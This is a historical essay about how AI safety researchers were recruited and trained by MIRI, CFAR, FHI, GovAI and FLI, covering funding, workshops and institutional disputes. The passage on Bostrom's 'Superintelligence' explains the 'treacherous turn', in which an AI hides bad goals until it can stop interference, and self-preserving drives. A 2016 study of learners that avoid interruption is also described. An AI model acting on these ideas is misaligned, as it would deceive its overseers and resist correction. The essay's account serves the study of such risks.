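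Scott Garrabrant, from the University of California, Los Angeles, attended a MIRI workshop in May 2015, and by September MIRI had announced that it was hiring him. MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) credits the summer workshops and a successful fundraiser for the hiring of Bárász, who had attended the original workshop in 2012, and Garrabrant. Andrew Critch, a co-founder of CFAR who had also attended MIRI's workshops, joined MIRI that month as its fifth research fellow. Nate Soares attended the December 2013 workshop while working at Google and became MIRI's executive director in 2015.

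The numbers are small, but two recruits in one summer mattered to an institute with five research fellows. Other participants took the ideas elsewhere or were already developing their own. Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna, who later worked on safety at AI companies, both attended in June 2015 as academic researchers. The attendance lists corroborate who attended and when, but they can't show how many people the workshops won over, because MIRI invited people who already knew the mathematics and had some interest in the subject.

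MIRI began reaching out to machine-learning researchers in 2016. It hosted a 22-day series of talks and workshops with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. More than fifty people from 25 institutions attended. Some built test environments for OpenAI's Gym, a toolkit for training AI systems, to study problems such as whether a system will let people interrupt it. Later that year, MIRI held three small workshops on safety problems that researchers could model in existing machine-learning systems.

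### The Summer Fellows Program

CFAR first ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program in July 2015, a three-week programme to prepare participants for research on superintelligence. The 2016 programme lasted sixteen days, and MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) describes its fourteen participants as ranging from undergraduates and startup founders to assistant professors.

The first four days were a CFAR retreat that taught techniques for noticing and correcting one's own mistakes. In "double crux", for example, two people who disagree look for a factual question whose answer would change both their minds. After a rest day, participants took a two-day course in MIRI's research agenda and then spent three days working on problems in groups, as at a research workshop. They spent the last three days practising forecasting, talking individually with MIRI researchers and planning what to do next.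 They also discussed the "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system could fail.

MIRI hired one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 programme. The organisers had needed at least fourteen good participants to run it, so at most about one in five joined MIRI. MIRI said the programme's main purpose was to build problem-solving skills and mathematical intuition, and that finding employees was a useful by-product. By 2019, when the programme ran for the fifth time, participants also studied the main disagreements among alignment researchers, which would have been useful to anyone going to work elsewhere.

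CFAR's ordinary workshops were less closely tied to MIRI. Between 2015 and 2018, CFAR's staff looked out for promising participants who might want to get involved, though most of its effort did not go into recruiting for MIRI. Participants who had signed up to learn about reasoning could welcome the introduction or be surprised that someone was trying to recruit them.

### Open Philanthropy's grants and doubts

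Supporters had long found MIRI's research hard to judge, and so did Open Philanthropy, its largest institutional funder. Before making its first grant to MIRI in 2016, Open Philanthropy asked for five pieces of work that MIRI considered particularly good. Four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and one graduate student took part in the review. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

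Open Philanthropy's advisers found MIRI's work difficult but mostly unimpressive, with the exception of one paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. Open Philanthropy judged the total output comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers agreed strongly that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI within twenty years using deep learning, the method behind today's language models. Open Philanthropy therefore gave MIRI $500,000 in total, rather than $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

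The reviewers already had ties to MIRI. Christiano had attended its first workshop, and Dewey one in Oxford in 2013. Open Philanthropy asked for papers by newer staff, partly to avoid assessing Christiano's own collaborations. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the work was good. That may well be true of unfamiliar research, but it also means a poor review would not have changed MIRI's mind.

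Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for making the grant anyway, including the possibility that its assessment was wrong. It also thought MIRI had inspired or helped other researchers who were doing useful work, and that funding it would increase the number of people thinking carefully about AI safety. But it believed MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid of being associated with it. If so, an estimate of MIRI's effect on the field should subtract the people it put off from those it brought in, though nobody knows either number.

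| Year | Grant to MIRI | What lay behind the amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Strong reservations about the research, outweighed by other considerations |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | A very positive outside review of one result |
| 2019 | About $2.65 million over two years | Combined judgements of a committee |
| 2020 | About $7.7 million over two years | Combined judgements of the same committee |

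Logical induction, a method developed by Garrabrant and colleagues, changed Open Philanthropy's mind in 2017. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and guarantees that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation reviewed the work very favourably. When Open Philanthropy announced the larger grant, it said that its advisers' opinions on balance still left it sceptical, but that there was now a more robust case that MIRI's research had some chance of being extremely valuable.

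Some of the money went directly to training. Open Philanthropy listed the summer fellows, workshops for computer scientists and internships among the activities planned for the 2019 grant. Separately, it gave $150,000 for a project to retrain people for AI safety work. MIRI (2020) estimated that the 2020 award, with the rest of the 2019 grant, would cover about 60% of its predicted budget for two years.

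### Dewey's case against the research, and the replies

In 2017 Dewey, by then leading Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, set out his own view in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. He began with the argument he found most convincing for the research, which was that people may be unable to intervene once an AI system becomes powerful enough. If its designers have no satisfactory account of how it should reason, they will make many mistakes, and even a minor one could be catastrophic. So researchers should first work out in principle how an ideal agent reasons.

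Dewey accepted much of this. But he doubted the resulting theories would apply to the systems people actually built, because he could find no case where a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone fix a problem in a real one. He was also struck that few AI researchers supported the work, and that even some who took alignment seriously did not. He estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the work would help significantly if researchers pursued little else, and about 10% once he allowed for other approaches.

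Dewey preferred to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He thought a rough model of human values would be enough for such a system to learn that people do not want it to kill them and that it should check with them when unsure, and that it could improve from there. He also expected earlier systems to fail in ways that would warn researchers if they needed deeper theory. He conceded that some failures might appear only in very capable systems, and that learned reasoning might be much harder to make safe in a machine far more powerful than a person.

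He gave an argument against his own reliance on expert opinion. He believed, partly from talking to a few philosophers who had studied it, that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. Experts could therefore overlook good work done outside universities. But he knew of no comparable expert endorsement for the rest of MIRI's research, and his conversations with Open Philanthropy's advisers persuaded him that their objections were technical.

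Soares called Dewey's version of the argument a decent summary but changed the emphasis. He worried about early design choices that look small but become very hard to undo. His example was a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes decades later. He did not expect an advanced AI to need a proof of safety or perfect code. He thought that if a careful team failed, the most likely reasons were that its system did not work, or that the system was visibly misaligned and the team could not fix it in time. He hoped for a theory that would help in the way probability theory helps engineers who never carry out the full calculation.

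Dewey asked for an example of a foreseeable failure that one of these research topics would address. MIRI's side answered that a better general understanding should help with many failures, and that a topic rarely matched a single one. This reasonably describes basic science, but it made the programme hard for outsiders to assess, because no particular practical success or failure would be strong evidence for or against it.

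Later developments support Dewey on the narrower question. The leading systems came from deep learning, and companies now train them extensively on human examples and judgements. One early contributor to MIRI's work on cooperation between programs has since written that agent foundations has little connection with aligning the AI now being developed, though he still loves it as mathematics. This does not show that learning from people will be enough for a superintelligence, which was the case MIRI cared about.

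Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from adding people who understood both machine learning and the risks. He thought agent foundations was less useful for this because few machine-learning researchers wanted to work on it. He still wanted somebody to pursue it, because other funders were likely to neglect it, and he considered MIRI about the right size.

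### Private research and a public forum

In 2017, MIRI's leaders grew more worried that advanced AI might arrive fairly soon, and they started a second line of research that relied more on engineering. In 2018 they adopted a policy of keeping much of the institute's research private unless publishing it was judged worthwhile. They reasoned that an insight into how intelligence works might help someone build a dangerous machine before anyone knew how to make it safe.

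The policy removed some of the material that had made MIRI's earlier training possible. In 2015 Eisenstat and his friends could read the institute's unfinished ideas, find the gaps and arrive at a workshop with questions. A student who started in 2019 could still read the older papers and "Embedded Agency", a 2018 introduction by Garrabrant and Abram Demski to the problems of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. But much of the newer research was unavailable, and outsiders could not judge from published results whether that research was going well.

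A team led by Oliver Habryka relaunched LessWrong in 2017, after many of its best writers had drifted away over several years. In 2018 the same team opened the AI Alignment Forum, which replaced a smaller forum MIRI had started for agent foundations. Only approved members could post there directly, but their posts also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone with an account could comment. Researchers from different organisations could argue in one place, and newcomers who didn't know any of them could get noticed by writing good comments.

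### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

MIRI needed programmers for its new engineering work. From February 2018 it and CFAR ran workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists about nine times a year, each with around fifteen participants. They recruited especially among functional programmers, who build software from mathematical functions. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes a four-day workshop at a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, with food, lodging and travel from anywhere in the world paid for. The last workshops took place in early 2020, before the pandemic.

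In *AIRCS Workshop*, Arthur, a French former postdoctoral researcher, described attending an AIRCS workshop while applying for a job at MIRI. He wrote that he first came across MIRI through Yudkowsky's novel and essays. After he completed an online quiz and two interviews, MIRI invited him to Bodega Bay and set him a well-paid two-day programming test. He did well on the test but still had no clear idea what he would do if MIRI hired him.

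Small groups rotated through sessions of about seventy minutes. Much of the teaching was CFAR material, which participants practised on a problem of their own, either personal or related to AI. They also did "circling", a group exercise in which people describe what they are feeling as they talk. One participant asked why they were spending so much of four days on this when they had come to discuss AI. Arthur enjoyed the company and left with a better understanding of why people feared AI. He did not learn how he could advance the research, which had been one of his main aims.

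Arthur was bothered most that staff who might influence a hiring decision were asking him to talk about his feelings and problems, when his biggest problem was that he needed a job. MIRI turned him down a few days later. Buck Shlegeris, the recruiter, replied that Arthur was an excellent programmer with little background in AI safety, and that the workshop had been a gamble on whether he would fit in anyway. Arthur wrote that he would have liked to know this beforehand. Shlegeris agreed that the arrangement was awkward and said he wished he knew how to improve it.

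Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, had a much happier experience. MIRI recruited him in 2018 and gave him a lot of freedom to choose what he worked on. He attended eight to ten of the workshops, partly to learn which ways of explaining AI risk worked with programmers like him. In the discussion of Arthur's post, he called the relationship mutually beneficial but said some of his projects would not work "behind closed doors" because they needed outside feedback. His remark is a small piece of evidence, from someone who sympathised with MIRI's aims, that secrecy had drawbacks.

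### Accounts of distress

The organisers knew that the subject could frighten people. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, asked Arthur's group to list reasons why thinking about AI risk might be a bad idea, and participants suggested that some people would panic and be unable to do anything. When Arthur asked why nobody gave a lecture on how soon dangerous AI might arrive, a MIRI researcher told him that they did not want to be the ones to explain why everyone was going to die. Arthur thought Salamon had set a rule against discussing AI safety with people who had not asked to hear about it. She replied that there was no rule and that she had been describing her own habit. She wrote that she tried to let people take in a difficult topic at their own pace, and that she was still adjusting the workshops in response to complaints like his.

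Arthur described discomfort, and he stressed that the staff had cared about the participants. A commenter who knew these events thought most people enjoyed them more than Arthur had. But he added that social gatherings across the rationalist and effective altruist communities often affected people's job prospects, and that he did not know what to do about it.

Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017, published a far more serious account on LessWrong in October 2021. She wrote that she had suffered a psychotic episode in 2017 and linked it partly to the secrecy and talk of catastrophe around MIRI and CFAR. Some commenters disputed her picture of the two organisations, and others blamed a social circle outside both. Her post is first-hand evidence of what she went through, but neither it nor the replies can establish what caused her illness, since psychosis can have several causes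 and people also fall ill in calmer workplaces. The allegation is still relevant to how such programmes should work, because an employer that tells young staff the world may end soon and asks them to keep their work secret makes it harder for them to get a second opinion from friends outside.

### From research to public warning

In 2020, the year of its largest grant from Open Philanthropy, MIRI's leadership concluded that neither its existing research nor the wider field was likely to succeed in time. MIRI now states that its efforts failed and that governments and companies should stop AI development until someone has solved alignment. This judgement carries some weight because the people who made it had hoped for a different result. But it also depends on their belief that a first serious mistake would be fatal, which many alignment researchers do not share.

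The change took several years. In 2021 and 2022 MIRI published its leaders' views on the situation and a series of dialogues with other alignment researchers. Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022) listed reasons to expect disaster. After ChatGPT made AI a popular topic, MIRI shifted much of its effort to communicating with the general public, and in 2024 it set up a team to work on the technical side of AI governance. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The same year, the governance team drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence and began research on an "Off Switch", a way for the world to halt dangerous AI development.

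MIRI has also gone back to training newcomers, this time for governance work. In *Announcing* (2025), yams, Barnett and colleagues set out a plan for an eight-week fellowship with the governance team in early 2026, paying $1,200 a week. Fellows would meet in Berkeley for the first week, pick a project from a list the team had prepared, and then work on it full time, mostly from home.

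## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005 to 2024

While the Singularity Institute was looking for recruits online, Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford to study some of the same dangers. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had also studied physics and computational neuroscience, knew Yudkowsky's arguments from the mailing list they both wrote on. FHI could offer newcomers a post at one of the world's best-known universities, which no charity in California could match, but it also had to follow the university's rules.

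### A three-year project

FHI's first funding came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. A small part of the gift paid for FHI for three years. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, repeats a story that Bostrom sat next to Martin at a dinner for donors, though the details are now hazy.

Apart from Bostrom, the institute had only three salaried researchers in its early years. One of them, Anders Sandberg, later wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). According to the report, they often had to take on less relevant research to pay the bills. Their first large project, funded by the European Union, was about the ethics of improving human mental abilities. Later a reinsurance company, Amlin, paid £0.9 million for research into whether insurers were endangering the whole industry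 by relying on the same models of catastrophes.

The staff worked on existential risk alongside these projects. In 2008 they held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke. They had also helped start the blog Overcoming Bias with Robin Hanson, a research associate of the institute.

AI became central to FHI's work almost by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and found that the chapter on AI kept growing. Attendees at FHI's first conference on AI, in January 2011, could read an early manuscript of the book, and the speakers included Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

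Many AI researchers doubted there was any science in AI safety, so FHI's staff began publishing at AI conferences. In a 2016 paper, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind studied how to interrupt a machine that learns from rewards. If interruptions reduce its reward, the machine may learn to avoid them. Armstrong and Orseau showed that some standard learning methods do not have this problem and that a small change can fix others.

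FHI also surveyed AI experts about the future. In a 2017 survey led by Katja Grace, respondents expected human-level AI within a few decades and gave some probability to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Sandberg doubts that such surveys forecast accurately, because the experts disagree so much. But the surveys did show some concern about AI well beyond Oxford and Berkeley.

### What "Superintelligence" argued

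Bostrom's chapter became *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). He argued that if people built a machine far more intelligent than themselves, its goals could determine humanity's future, and that those goals would probably be wrong unless someone solved a hard problem first.

Part of the argument was the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. A superintelligence's only goal could be to make paperclips, and greater intelligence would not make it kinder. Bostrom combined this with the instrumental convergence thesis, which developed Omohundro's argument that almost any advanced AI would tend to protect itself and gather resources.

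How much time people would have to respond depends on how fast such a machine improves. Bostrom expressed this as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

In Bostrom's formula, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows is optimisation power, the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, which is how hard the system is to improve. People supply the effort at first, but once the system does most of the work of improving itself, optimisation power grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, because the easy improvements have run out, the two effects cancel and the system improves at a steady rate. Bostrom expected the final stage to be explosive, but nobody had measured recalcitrance, so people who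 expected slower progress could use the same formula with their own guess.

Bostrom also argued that tests might not reveal bad goals. A weak system that had goals its designers would reject would do best to behave well until it was strong enough to stop them from interfering. He called the moment when it stopped cooperating the "treacherous turn". If such a turn is possible, good behaviour in the laboratory is poor evidence of safety, which is one reason many early researchers thought alignment had to work the first time.

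Bostrom considered limiting what a superintelligence could do, for example by confining it, but he expected such limits to hold only for a while. He thought good goals would last longer, but nobody knew how to write human values as computer code. He was drawn to specifying a process by which the machine could work out what people would want if they had thought more carefully.

Eric Drexler, an engineer at the institute, made one of the best-developed objections in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that it was often unnecessary to build a single agent with its own goals, as people usually imagined. Companies could instead develop many AI services, each for a limited task, which together would provide much of what people wanted from a superintelligence. His argument resembles Karnofsky's earlier case for tool AI, and Sandberg thinks it anticipated many later developments in language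 models. Companies have since built agents as well, so the argument now looks better as a description of what is possible than as a prediction of what companies would choose.

### Did the book bring people in?

*Superintelligence* was a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it. Musk soon donated to FHI. Ough reports that Sam Altman, who had just taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the book "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. Altman and Musk were among the founders of OpenAI the following year. The book may have influenced them, but the order of events doesn't show that either man would have acted differently without it.

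There is better evidence that the book attracted attention and money than that it attracted researchers. FHI's income rose substantially after the book came out, and Open Philanthropy later became its most important funder. In explaining why he changed his mind, Karnofsky also mentions how machine-learning researchers received the book. But sales figures and praise from billionaires don't show how many people chose to work on alignment because of it. Many readers will also have met the same arguments on LessWrong, so it is hard to credit the book alone.

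### How the institute trained people

Bostrom looked for very able people willing to work on questions that had no established method. Researchers did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in traditional journals. There were few planning meetings. Much of the training was conversation in rooms full of whiteboards, where philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists criticised one another's ideas. Sandberg recalls often not reaching his office because colleagues drew him into a discussion on the way.

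Most of this depended on getting a job there. The institute generally offered contracts of two or three years, because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, and it extended about 30% of them. Sandberg thought this let FHI take chances on unusual people and favoured those who loved the work. The philosopher Richard Chappell disagreed when the report was discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum, under Pablo's (2024) post *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. He pointed out that short contracts also put off mid-career academics, especially those with families, who will not give up a permanent post for a temporary one. Mid-career academics are often the best able to supervise beginners.

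By 2018 the institute was trying to train the kind of researcher it had struggled to hire. Many applicants seemed too attached to a narrow topic and not interested enough in how it connected with other people's work. The Research Scholars Programme, under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, therefore brought in promising young researchers for two years to learn from the staff and contribute to their discussions. FHI also began to fund doctoral students across Oxford, in subjects including law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. Undergraduates could come for the summer, and the institute usually hosted visiting academics.

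At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. A floor plan from October 2019 shows its offices at their fullest.

The institute had close ties with effective altruism. Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, was a senior researcher at FHI, and the institute ran a joint project on policy priorities with the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2021 it moved into Trajan House, a building it shared with the Centre and similar charities. Effective altruists took up FHI's work on existential risk, and FHI came to choose topics partly by asking where its research would make the most difference.

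A newcomer could meet possible colleagues, employers and funders in a small circle, many of whom shared the same assumptions. In personal reflections quoted in the comments on Pablo's post, Sandberg wrote that if FHI had an intellectual failing, it was probably that its members developed a shared picture of the world that may have needed to be challenged more often. He hoped for more institutes that did not all think alike.

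### Where its people went

| Person | Work at FHI | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Administrator | First executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge |
| Daniel Dewey | AI safety research | Programme officer at Open Philanthropy |
| Jan Leike | AI safety research | Head of alignment at OpenAI, then a post at Anthropic |
| Stuart Armstrong | AI safety research | Co-founder of a company trying to build safe AI |
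| Jade Leung | AI governance | Adviser on AI to the British prime minister and chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Ben Garfinkel | AI governance | Executive director of the Centre for the Governance of AI |

Leike attended a MIRI workshop in 2015 as an academic researcher, so he was already interested in AI safety by the time he was working on it at FHI in 2016. The institute gave him colleagues and time, which may have mattered a great deal. After leaving FHI, he helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people judge a system's answers and developers use those judgements to train it. The method became a standard part of building chatbots.

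Two members of the Research Scholars Programme worked with Owain Evans, an alignment researcher at FHI, on a test of whether language models give truthful answers. According to Ough, major developers still use it. This is good evidence that newcomers did useful research in the programme, but it doesn't show how a typical scholar fared. A list of prominent alumni doesn't show this either, because it leaves out those who tried the field and left.

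Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, founded in 2012 by the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the donor Jaan Tallinn, gave such researchers another university to apply to. Ó hÉigeartaigh did much of the practical work of starting it while still involved with FHI. The two institutes studied many of the same dangers and collaborated. For example, Shahar Avin from Cambridge led a session at FHI in 2019 that produced *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players explore how competition over AI might develop. Sandberg valued having a sibling institute that approached the same questions differently.

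### The Centre for the Governance of AI

FHI's researchers came to think that a technical solution to alignment would not be enough, because a company or government might not use it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled a race in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything. In such a race, a team that takes time over safety risks losing to one that does not, so even teams that understand the danger may skip precautions.

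The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to start a programme on how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. It published a research agenda in 2018 and grew into FHI's largest team. In 2021 it left the university to escape the Faculty of Philosophy's restrictions and became the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI. By the end of 2025, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it had 40 full-time staff, about as many as FHI at its peak, and had moved to London.

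GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026* describes the organisation's main training programme, a three-month fellowship. Each fellow has a supervisor and spends the first two weeks exploring the field before choosing a research project. Fellows then meet their supervisor every week, attend seminars and Q&As with experts, and comment on one another's drafts. A project might become a journal article, a policy report or a newspaper piece. The winter fellows received £11,000 and the summer fellows £12,000.

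Applicants submit written answers, take an automated assessment of about twenty minutes, complete a paid work test and have an interview. They do not need a particular degree, although GovAI expects the strongest candidates to have relevant graduate study or professional experience. In 2025 it received 18,000 applications, up from 9,700 the year before, and took 81 fellows, or roughly one for every 220 applications. The director's introduction to the same report gives the number of fellows as 74.

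GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents 36 fellows, about as many as GovAI took in all of 2024. GovAI planned to take about 100 during 2026, in London and Washington. For the summer it added a track for people who want to work in operations, communications or programme management, because organisations in the field were struggling to fill these posts. Some projects on this track have come from employers such as the AI Security Institute.

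GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary posts or other fields, including technical AI safety. The figure suggests that the fellowship often leads to work in the field, but it is hard to tell how much GovAI contributed, because it selects people partly for a serious interest in an AI governance career. GovAI turns away many applicants, so it would be well placed to follow up those who narrowly missed a place and compare them with its alumni.

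*Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an outside analysis of more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, including GovAI's, estimates that 80% now work in AI safety. The estimate came from a quick exercise that used AI tools and subjective judgements. It counts any work in AI safety, so it does not contradict GovAI's lower figure for governance jobs.

### The freeze on hiring and fundraising

FHI was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. By the late 2010s the institute was larger than the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

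The institute's administrators found the university's procedures exhausting. After both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, Carrick Flynn had to read and write 308 emails before FHI could spend it. His colleagues called this amount of work "one Oxford". The faculty had complaints too, most of them small. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system, travelled without risk assessments, and once forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card that the faculty was paying for.

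In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money, apart from occasional negotiated exceptions. The institute could not replace people when their short contracts ended, and the Research Scholars Programme could not take new scholars. Much of the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy granted in 2018 remained unspent. A team that had forecast the first wave of COVID-19 found a donor willing to pay for a worldwide version, but the university's procedures made it too difficult to accept the money and hire outside software engineers.

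FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, a move that staff said was badly received. Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with his staff and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom believed this set the institute back by about a year. By June 2022 the institute's headcount had fallen to its 2017 level.

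### Bostrom's 1996 email

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that someone was about to publish an email he had sent to the Extropians list in 1996, when he was 23. He published it himself, with an apology. In the email he defended blunt ways of speaking. His example was a sentence claiming that Black people were less intelligent than white people, which he said he thought was true. In the same email he denied disliking Black people or wanting anyone to treat them badly, but he used a racial slur to describe how others would hear the sentence.

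In his apology, Bostrom called the email disgusting and completely repudiated it. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care was deeply unfair and could lead to differences in outcomes, sometimes including cognitive ability. He said he lacked the expertise to judge whether genes also contributed to differences between groups. Readers could reasonably want a clearer answer, since the email had made a claim about group differences. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology, and one former member called it insensitive.

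Émile P. Torres, the critic who had found the email, argued that the email and the apology were evidence that eugenics motivated longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. FHI had done much to develop longtermism. The accusation concerned the institute's research as well as its director, because its staff had written about human enhancement for years. A 2014 paper by Shulman and Bostrom, for example, discussed selecting embryos for intelligence.

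Bostrom's 1996 email is much stronger evidence of what he believed then than of why other people became longtermists. His best-known argument for longtermism, in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), depends on how many people could live in the future and makes no claim about race. People can dispute whether research on genetic enhancement is wise without deciding what motivated it.

Oxford suspended Bostrom during its investigation and forbade him to contact his colleagues. In August 2023 a university representative told him that they did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. He returned to work, but FHI had spent months without a director when its future was already in doubt.

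### The end of the institute

Senior staff considered hiring a chief executive to run the institute while Bostrom led its research. They also discussed joining an Oxford college, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving the university. None of these plans succeeded, partly because staff valued their connection with Oxford. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

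In its closing statement, FHI attributed this to growing "administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Oxford said in a short statement that it regularly reviews how it organises research and had decided after such a review to close FHI. It acknowledged the institute's important contribution but gave no reason for the decision. Bostrom said the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had played no part. Oxford has not contradicted him. The email cannot explain the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public.

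Former staff disagree about who was responsible for the institute's closure. In the discussion under Pablo's post, Flynn wrote that Oxford had killed the institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had dealt with the faculty for four years, thought the biggest cause was probably Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship. He also criticised FHI for praising administrators who worked absurd hours instead of fixing the problems that made those hours necessary. Flynn confirmed that one colleague, Tanya Singh, had worked 21- or 22-hour days, and warned others not to copy her.

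In his final report, Sandberg accepted that FHI was partly to blame. He wrote that it had put too little effort into university politics, misjudged how its messages would sound to other academics and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. These admissions are more credible because he was sympathetic to the institute and had been there almost from the start. They also match what Cotton-Barratt had written privately in 2021.

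The faculty's side is much harder to assess. Chris Timpson, its chair from 2018, declined to comment to Ough. Ough's magazine receives money from Open Philanthropy, once FHI's largest donor. The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied the long-term future, belonged to the same faculty and was still open when FHI closed, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation. Ough describes that institute as less eccentric and easier for academics to understand, which fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that FHI's conduct mattered. But poor relations alone do not explain why the faculty would stop a research group from raising its own money, and neither Oxford nor the faculty has publicly explained that decision.

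## Organisations that recruited machine-learning academics

The Future of Humanity Institute was part of Oxford's philosophy faculty, but most people who built AI systems worked in computer science departments or companies. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) tried to interest them with a conference and grants. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a centre where doctoral students could work on AI risk, and the Center for AI Safety later offered researchers free computing and prizes. Established academics already have their own topics, so an organisation could attract many of them without changing what they studied.

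### The Puerto Rico conference

The physicist Max Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in March 2014 with Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. In January 2015, when volunteers still did all its work, FLI brought AI researchers to San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a long weekend with economists, lawyers and people who worried about superintelligence.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) recruited well-known AI researchers to help organise its 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. The scientific committee, listed in *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), included all three founders of DeepMind, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Stuart Russell and Google's Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. A professor who would have ignored an invitation from MIRI had more reason to accept one from this committee.

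The caption to the group photograph lists nearly eighty people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Nick Bostrom attended. So did Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning (training systems through reward), and Thomas Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI later that year, were also there.

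Some participants were early in their careers. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* describes Krakovna, Paul Christiano and Owain Evans as doctoral students. János Kramár, one of the local organisers, had been a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute in 2010 and had run two MIRIx workshops in Boston. Some of the people who took the older network's concerns to the academics therefore came from that network.

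The organisers kept journalists out and let nobody repeat a talk or remark without the speaker's permission. They did not make the conference public until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a LessWrong post from the time. This let professors take superintelligence seriously at the conference without newspapers reporting it.

They also approached the most contentious topic gradually. Apart from a talk by Russell on the long-term future, the first day dealt mainly with law, economics and jobs. On Sunday morning the speakers discussed how and when people might build human-level AI, but questions about such a machine's goals did not come up on the programme until four in the afternoon. Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman then spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Yudkowsky on the panel. On both full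 days, participants had more than two hours after lunch for small discussions or time on the beach.

This was a sensible way to get sceptics and believers talking. But the discussions were confidential, so there is no public record of who changed their mind. The only evidence of the conference's effect is what participants did afterwards.

### An open letter that many people could sign

FLI circulated an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, lists research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft among the signatories, along with DeepMind's founders. The physicist Stephen Hawking also signed.

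A longer research agenda accompanied the letter. In its published version, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, covered law and economics as well as computer science, and they divided the problem of making AI robust into four parts. The cleaning robot that hides litter can illustrate them:

- Verification means proving that the robot's program meets its specification, for example that it never enters a locked room.
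- Validity concerns whether the specification captures what people want. A robot that meets a target of "no visible litter" by hiding the litter fails here.
- Security means preventing an outsider from taking over the robot.
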